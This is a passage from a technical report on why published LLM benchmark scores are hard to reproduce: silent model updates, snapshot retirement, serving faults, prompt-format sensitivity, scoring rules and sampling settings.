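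The clearest recent case of a model changing while its name stayed the same involves an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT models respond to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. GPT-5 marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help.

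In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested the model behind the API name gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 opening messages. They compared the results with mid-August results for the same messages and API name, taken from the existing benchmark SpiralBench. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by October, with a margin that Kirgis and colleagues describe as similar in scale. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found a smaller imbalance in the same direction, with average intensities of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful.

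Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a separate project produced the August results. But Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for chatgpt-4o-latest and found roughly the same behaviour on both dates. A change in the simulated user or the grader should have shifted the results for both models, so the difference probably came from gpt-5-chat-latest itself.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, and cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI's documentation described gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to the snapshot then used in ChatGPT. This update is the likely explanation, although the tests are dated only to "early October" and some may have come before it. A reader who saw only the two sets of scores could not have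 known about the update. The comparison with GPT-4o can no longer be repeated either, because OpenAI set 17 February 2026 as the date for removing chatgpt-4o-latest from the API.

Such updates are routine. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, in ChatGPT and under the API name gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a huge change". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, in ChatGPT and the API, that made its answers shorter and easier to read. Changes in style can also affect benchmark scores, as happened in 2023 when GPT-4 added text around its code.

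### Whether a snapshot stays fixed

Liu (2026) claims in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that a dated snapshot changed, although such snapshots are supposed to stay fixed. The June 2026 study used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. A second model answered tasks with one of eleven strategies, such as working step by step, and GPT-4o decided whether the answer beat one written with a standard strategy. A program then chose winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much earlier practice on one type of task altered the mix of strategies the program settled on for another type, with zero meaning no difference.

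In eight runs in May 2026, the measure averaged 1.176 and never fell below 0.738. In eight June runs with the same procedure and snapshot name, it was always zero. Liu concluded that an unannounced update to the model was the only plausible explanation.

Chance is very unlikely to explain this result, but there are other explanations. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, api2d, and could not see how it handled the requests. The reseller could have sent the June requests to another model, or returned replies that Liu's software could not use. The zeros suggest a fault of this kind. The program chooses strategies partly at random, so two rounds of practice should produce at least slightly different mixes even if the judge has no consistent preferences. We would expect a difference of exactly zero if the mix had stopped updating. Liu also reports zero accuracy in a separate GPT-4o test, and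 excludes that result as a data artefact.

Liu's own follow-up is the strongest evidence against a lasting update. On 27 June 2026, Liu ran the test again through another reseller, DMXAPI, and the effect returned, averaging 1.254 and 1.007 in two sets of five runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it must have changed it back within weeks or served different versions to different resellers. A problem at api2d is a simpler explanation. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a replication through the official API in one passage, but says in another that nobody attempted such a replication. The study shows that results obtained through a reseller can reverse within weeks, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI altered a dated snapshot.

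Chishti and colleagues describe a smaller incident, in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all their tests one day, but its version the next day failed one. They suspected an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure. However, the failure could easily be chance, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand through the public website, and saw answers to identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

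### Detecting changes from log probabilities

Regular benchmark tests could in principle show how much hosted models change, but they cost too much for most outsiders. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which describes this attempt, presents a method that costs about 14 cents per model per year when run hourly.

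The method relies on a by-product of text generation. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. These log probabilities carry much more information than the chosen token, because a small change to the model can shift all of them while the token stays the same. The test then works as follows:

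1. Send the model a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. Repeat the request to get a set of readings. The values vary a little even if nothing has changed, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation.
3. Collect a second set of readings later. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest log probability in that reply as a stand-in.
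4. Average each token's log probability within each set, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Mix the two sets together, split them at random many times, and repeat step 4 for each split. If very few random splits give a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

With n tokens, and with a and b as a token's average log probability in the first and second sets, the quantity in step 4 is

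S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)/n

If three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in the first set and −0.9, −1.4 and −2.6 in the second, the differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and S is 0.3. Whether 0.3 is large depends on how much the readings normally vary, which the random splits in step 5 measure.

To see how sensitive the test was, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They scored each detection method by how often it gave a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, a set of 100 algebra questions 87.8%, and a method that compares longer samples of text 67.0%. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning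 that takes less compute and changes the model much less per step.

They also tracked 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services and seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which hosting companies run for customers. Open weights protect a comparison from version drift only if the researchers run a saved copy or know exactly what the host is running.

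Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in 19 services on OpenAI's own API, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot in Liu's study, which they followed from June to December 2025. This is the best available evidence that OpenAI's snapshots stay fixed, but it does not cover June 2026, and the live test was much less sensitive than the laboratory one. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the typical listed token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. Light fine-tuning could produce an S well below that threshold.

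The observation time was also limited, with the 19 services tracked for a combined 6.9 years. If changes happen independently, finding none in that time is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 0.4 large changes per service per year. The average across all providers was 0.86. Microsoft's Azure, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, had two suspected changes in four services, one of them on GPT-4o.

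Many services cannot be tracked this way because they don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, returned them. Even when the test detects a change, a researcher can't use it to decide what to do about an old score, because the prompt is a single letter and the result doesn't show whether the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose, fell or stayed the same.

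### What providers disclose, and when they withdraw models

Providers' own records could fill some of these gaps. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) checked the public documents of nine model developers and seven hosting companies. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and is not publicly disclosed. The change can be to filters, hidden instructions or the rules that route requests, as well as to the weights.

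All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only five documented names that customers could use to stay on one snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a public record of changes, but these records covered launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. One person did the scoring and a co-author then audited the evidence, so individual scores could be debatable.

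Some providers state that they change which model an alias points to. Google writes in its documentation that an auto-updated Gemini alias "always points to the latest stable model". The most extreme case in the study is DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat, which went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published release notes for these changes, but they would still mislead a reader who took the name for a fixed model.

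Company reports are a common source of copied scores, but they don't always identify the snapshot tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety tests, refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to identify which snapshot had produced the results. Anthropic came closest to providing this information. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the figures are the highest across several internal versions.

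No developer gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its report, since the provider itself supplies the name returned with each answer. A firmer link between name and model is possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents, and keeps old versions available, so a researcher who noted the hash can return to exactly the same files. Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Six of the nine developers either prohibited benchmarking or had terms against competing products that could extend to benchmarking.

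Even a snapshot that never changes can be re-run only until its provider retires it. OpenAI will shut down gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on 14 January 2027, about 29 months after the date in its name. The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 will last 16 months, and gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 is due to last just over 12. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal reasons require less, but it gave three months for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. If a research group submits a paper with a GPT-4.1 baseline this month, the model may be unavailable by the time the reviews arrive.

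A model can also disappear from one company's service before another's. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. Researchers who miss the first deadline can therefore sometimes re-run a baseline on another service, provided it runs the model in the same way.

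OpenAI is also closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models. It stopped accepting organisations new to the service in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start training jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down customers' fine-tuned models when it shuts down the models they came from. This removes the main way to give an OpenAI model the same extra training as an open one before comparing them.

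### Serving faults and the limits of outside observation

A hosted model can give worse answers without any change to its weights because of a fault in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year.

The first fault began on 5 August, when software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could handle much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic across servers, the share rose, peaking at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got obvious errors in their code.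 The third fault came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, and sometimes dropped the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The effect on a benchmark score would have depended on the hour of the test. If a misdirected request had been 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average score by less than 0.2 points, and a fault affecting 16% would have lowered it by about 3 points. Some users fared worse than average because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a test with long conversations could have lost more. Researchers could not have detected the fault from the model name, and a later re-run would have given a different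 score for no apparent reason.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Staff did not at first connect the wave of complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

A second episode looked similar to users but had a different cause. For about six weeks in spring 2026, people complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the complaints to three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The API and the model's weights had not changed. Researchers comparing programming tools in those weeks would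 therefore have measured a real decline that the model did not cause and that tests through the API would not have shown.

Outside observers can tell that outputs changed, and sometimes when, but not why, because they see only the answers of the whole product. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate changes to the model from changes to the systems that run it, because any systematic change can make results impossible to reproduce. They asked some providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

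The cause of a score change matters most when interpreting a gap between two models. If a hosted model's score falls because of a routing fault, a fine-tuned model that overtakes it may lose its lead once the provider repairs the fault, whereas the lead may last if the score fell because the provider retrained the model. Users often suspect that companies lower quality on purpose to save computing power. OpenAI denied this in 2023, and Anthropic says that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot check either statement from the answers they receive. Even a provider with full access cannot always identify the cause. After an extensive investigation, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, and it reversed the change there as a precaution.

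## Experiments on prompt wording and format

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the wording or format of the prompt changes but the task stays the same. Researchers can measure it by running one model on the same questions with different prompts. This gives clearer evidence than comparing two published scores, because only the prompt differs between the tests.

### Layouts with the same meaning

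Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on prompt wording and format, changing only the layout of the prompt. They presented the work, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, at ICLR in May 2024. The models they tested are now old.

They broke each layout into parts. A field had a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other parts were the capitalisation of the labels, the spacing between fields and the numbering of the answer options. A program swapped these parts for common alternatives, for example "PASSAGE" for "Passage" or "II" for "B". The label wording stayed the same, so every layout had the same meaning.

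Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they drew ten prompt layouts at random and kept the worked examples and their order the same. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect of layout.

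They also tested GPT-3.5 on a pool of 320 layouts. Running every layout in full would have cost too much, so a search program used most of its questions to test the layouts that looked best or worst so far. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

The spread between the highest and lowest scores can only grow as researchers test more prompt layouts, so it overstates the likely effect of an arbitrary choice of prompt. The standard deviation across layouts is a better guide. Its median across 30 tasks was about 4 points, close to the 3 points assumed earlier for an unknown prompt effect.

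The most important result for comparing models is that the better of two layouts on one model was often not the better one on another. If one layout scored lower than another on the first model, it also scored lower on the second in only 56% to 61% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment shows only that the relation is weak, not that "the best format for one model is rarely the best for another", as the finding is sometimes retold.

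A shared prompt can therefore favour one model. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 74% with layout A and 68% with layout B, and a hosted model scores 70% and 75%. The fine-tuned model leads by 4 points under A and trails by 7 under B, although both models get the same prompt in each test. Sclar and colleagues saw such reversals between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. When either model led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 under another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

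Fine-tuned models may be especially sensitive to prompt format, since their training examples often share one layout. A test that uses that layout gives them an advantage over hosted models.

### One character between worked examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested an even smaller change, varying only the character that separates worked examples. They tried 30 options, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

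| Model | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge | Spread on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 points | 5.8 points | 29.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 points | 2.6 points | 40.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 points | 10.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 points | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |

Overall, the larger Llama model's scores were no steadier than the smaller one's. The spread in scores was much smaller on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU.

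Su and colleagues' full MMLU results support a narrower claim than their statement that changing this one character can put any model in the lead. When the three smaller models share a separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama-3.1-8B can come first only if the models get different separators. For example, it scores 52.0% with a line break, ahead of Qwen (47.0%) and Gemma (41.0%) with a slash. Such a mismatch can easily occur when one group measures its own model and copies the other models' scores.

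GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "at" sign. Three of the 30 characters account for most of that spread, and the other 27 gave scores between 65.1% and 78.6%. Su and colleagues could not get the probabilities from GPT-4o that they used to score the open-weight models, so they used a program to search its written answers for a letter. The standard search pattern failed to read many answers correctly, so they wrote a new one. Some of the lowest scores may still come from answers that the program misread.

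### Finding the best prompt for each model

If no prompt suits every model, researchers could look for the best one for each. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how reliable this search is. They wrote 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and ranked them for three small open-weight models, repeating the ranking on five random samples of questions.

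With 200 questions per sample, the prompt rankings were fairly similar across samples, but the top prompt often changed. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the rankings correlated at 0.86 on average, yet four different prompts ranked first across the five samples. For every combination of the three models and two tests, between three and five prompts ranked first at least once. The search reliably identified poor prompts but couldn't determine which of the good ones was best.

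The highest of 20 scores is also likely to be partly lucky. If authors use the same few hundred questions to choose a prompt and to report its score, the score will tend to be too high. This can happen on either side of a comparison, because a provider may have chosen the prompt for its published score in the same way. Du and colleagues tested each chosen prompt on a sample that wasn't used to choose it, although random samples from one benchmark can share some questions.

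### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Changing the prompt can lower a model's score either because the model gives more wrong answers or because it gives right answers in a form the scoring software doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring software.

They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For the multiple-choice tests, they first scored the four open-weight models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, a common method that doesn't use a written answer. They then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

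Hua and colleagues used two measures. The first is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 templates. The second shows whether the models stay in the same order. For each pair of templates they calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_K²)/(K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and each d is the number of places that one model moves between the two templates. They then averaged ρ over all pairs. With four models, an unchanged order gives 1, swapping the top two gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1.

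On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemma-2-9B fell from 28 points under the probability rule to 0.5 points with the judge. The rankings also became steadier:

| Test | Probability rule, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison with the first because both cover the same models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the order of the four open models still changed considerably when the judge was used. Including the three proprietary models widens the range of ability, which probably contributes to the 0.90 for all seven.

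Rule-based scoring can also work well. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the scoring software recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and the rankings correlated at 0.96 with or without the judge. The judge also reduced the variation in older models' scores. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so scoring probably also caused part of the sensitivity measured in models of that generation.

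Hua and colleagues checked the judge against three students, who mostly agreed with it. On 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, the students gave Gemma-2's answers the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. So a new prompt can change which questions the model gets right while leaving its score almost unchanged, which adds noise to a paired comparison.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) independently supports the argument about scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small open-weight models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge. Their software accepted an answer only if the response or its last line began with the correct letter. The average score was 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the software instead searched for phrases such as "Final answer", the same responses scored 75.5%.

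The scoring rule can change which prompt looks better. On one task in Sclar and colleagues' experiment, a layout without colons scored 82.6% and one with colons scored 4.3% when the software picked the most probable valid answer. When the software instead checked the start of the written output, the layout without colons scored 33.2% and the one with colons scored 61.2%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also report results that are harder to explain by scoring. When they moved the instruction away from the text it referred to, all five models lost between 6 and 47 points of accuracy at sorting news stories by topic and at judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive. On two reasoning tests, accuracy changed by at most about 6 points in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a short text placed after the instruction can look like something to continue instead of something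 to classify, but they did not test this.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, reduced the scoring problem by translating every reply into a standard answer letter before comparing replies. For each factual question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. The average was 94% for paraphrases, 87% for changes of layout and 49% for changes in the order of the options. The 49% figure may understate the models' consistency. Kamal and colleagues describe translating replaced labels back to the original letters, but for reordered options they mention only tracking the correct answer. If they compared the letters themselves, a model that chose the same option after it moved from A to C would count as inconsistent.

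When a language model is used as a judge, the wording of its prompt also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions for marking answers to a reading test. The models' positions changed in 43% of the comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 samples, so some of the models may have been nearly tied. Hua and colleagues found little change when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but changing the judge is a different test from rewording its prompt.

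Hua and colleagues make the more convincing argument about multiple-choice tests of models trained to follow instructions. But they did not re-score Sclar and colleagues' prompt layouts with a judge, so they have not shown that the sensitivity there was mainly an artefact of scoring. Whether it was matters less for a copied score than for a general claim about models. If earlier authors used a strict scoring rule, their published score includes the rule's mistakes, even if the model handled the prompt well.

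### Evidence from newer models

The research group Epoch AI compared how four public harnesses present GPQA-Diamond:

| Harness | Instruction to the model | System message (standing instructions) | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line that gives the letter in a set form | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
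| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Puts the question first, then asks for the letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Asks for a last line in the same set form, without asking for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures at high reasoning effort. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with a single set-up varied by about as much.

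The prompt could still have had a real effect of several points, which a test of 198 questions is too small to detect. If we treat the highest and lowest scores as two separate tests of 198 questions, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points. However, Epoch AI found that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs, which gives users of those scores some reassurance. It concludes that prompts usually matter little for modern reasoning models on simple tests like this one, but can matter much more when a model works as an agent through a scaffold.

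In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, models scored about the same on average with rewritten prompts as with the originals. The paper also reports how often a model solved both versions of a problem. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, this share was clearly lower than their ordinary accuracy, so they solved some problems in one version but not the other. For the newer GPT-5.5, the difference was only 0.76%.

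Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects by making more disruptive changes. They added typos, odd spacing, extra context and stray characters at the start and end of the prompt, and they also paraphrased the questions. The table gives the largest loss within each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Stray characters at the ends | Paraphrase |
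|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 points | 5.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

The last two columns are more relevant to published scores, because two research groups are more likely to differ in layout and wording than in the number of typos. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 points on those changes, but GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing. Both models answered with little or no reasoning. Letting Opus reason step by step raised its accuracy, but only reduced its average loss on the most harmful word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and took the worst result in each group, so chance makes all these losses look somewhat larger.

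Prompt wording and format are therefore most likely to have large effects with older models, worked examples in the prompt, short classification tasks and strict scoring. The effects are most likely to be small when a recent reasoning model answers plain questions and the scoring software extracts its answers correctly. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and sensitivity to the prompt.

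A small effect can change a ranking when the models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, tested 15 models with three prompts. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. The top and bottom groups stayed separate, but some models in the middle, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places. A fine-tuned model that leads a hosted one by 2 points is similarly close to its competitor.

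### Working back from an old score

None of these experiments can identify the prompt behind an old score if nobody recorded it. They show how much the prompt might have changed the score, usually based on other models and tests, and they give no general rule for whether it raised or lowered the score.

If the model is still available, researchers can try likely prompts until one reproduces the published score, but a match doesn't show that they have found the original prompt. Suppose a paper had reported 41% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU without giving its prompt. When Su and colleagues varied only the separator, five of the 30 they tested gave a score that rounds to 41%. Each of those five could also affect a rival model differently. Gemma-2-9B scores 45.3% with a comma, which puts it ahead of Llama, but 36.6% with a closing bracket, which puts it behind. The ranking would therefore depend on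 which matching separator the researchers found first.

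## Effects of sampling settings, agent software and serving

Recovering an old prompt would still leave much of the test unknown, because a score also depends on the sampling settings, the number of attempts counted, the tools the model could use and the hardware it ran on.

### Sampling settings and the number of attempts

Sampling settings act on the probabilities that a model calculates for each possible next token. A temperature of T replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). Temperatures below 1 favour the likeliest tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one. Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens. If its setting, top_p, is 0.9, the software keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and picks only from that group. With four possible tokens, the settings work like this:

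| Token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, top_p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 64% | 100% | 50% |
| B | 27% | 23% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 18% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If they reach the length limit first, the harness marks the question wrong. The reasoning effort setting, often low, medium or high, controls how much working they write.

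Papers also count attempts in different ways. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A single attempt scores either 0% or 100%, while the average over many attempts will be close to 60%. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time, and at least one of the five is right 99% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If its chance is 40%, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time. Researchers use "pass@1" both for a single attempt and for an average over attempts, while "pass@5" means at least one success in five.

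How repeated attempts are counted makes a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each task, the model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE-Preview, a fine-tuned open-weight model, on the benchmark ten times. The model solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt on average. They estimated that it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

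### What happened when researchers re-tested small reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists the settings behind published scores for 21 open-weight models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and attempts per question from 1 to 64. The developers used at least six different harnesses.

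Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on AIME 2024, the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and 500 problems from MATH. They varied one condition at a time, and the table gives the largest difference they report for each.

| Condition | What they compared | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (the number that starts the random choices) | 20 seeds | 15 points |
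| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| top_p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computer clusters | 8 points |
| Harness | Two harnesses, two models | 4.5 points |

Lowering the length limit also reduced accuracy, as did leaving out the chat template meant for a model trained to follow instructions.

Small tests make such swings likely. AIME has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, so two lucky answers raise the score by almost 7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is too high for AIME. If the answers are independent, the expected standard deviation on 30 questions is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their final results it is mostly between 3 and 7, so the 15 points are probably the difference between the best and worst of 20 runs. They recommend at least ten runs on small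 tests. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

Part of the hardware effect is probably chance too. If a model's score varies by about 6 points from run to run, ten-run averages from five identical clusters would typically spread over about 4 points. The evidence for a harness effect is even weaker. One model scored 26.6% with both harnesses and the other scored 22.2% and 17.7%, but each figure is an average of only three runs.

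Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-tested published fine-tuned models under one set-up, with the best sampling settings they found for each. Some developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Others had used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, here written by larger models. These are some of the results on AIME 2024 and on the newer AIME 2025:

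| Fine-tuned model | Method | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 31.3% | 22.3% → 22.7% |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 34.7% | 22.3% → 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

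The first four models were all trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, they considered only DeepScaleR clearly better across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning worked better on models with little prior training in reasoning. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on the MATH problems, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning gave large gains that mostly held up on AIME 2025.

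The case against some of the smaller gains is weaker than it looks. It relies on the gains falling within the range of the original model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the error expected from run-to-run variation in the difference between two such averages. The drop in the gain to 1.7 points on AIME 2025 is a better reason for doubt.

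### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A hosted model can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tiny difference can change an answer. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% as the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the software picked "have" instead and the rest of the answer changed.

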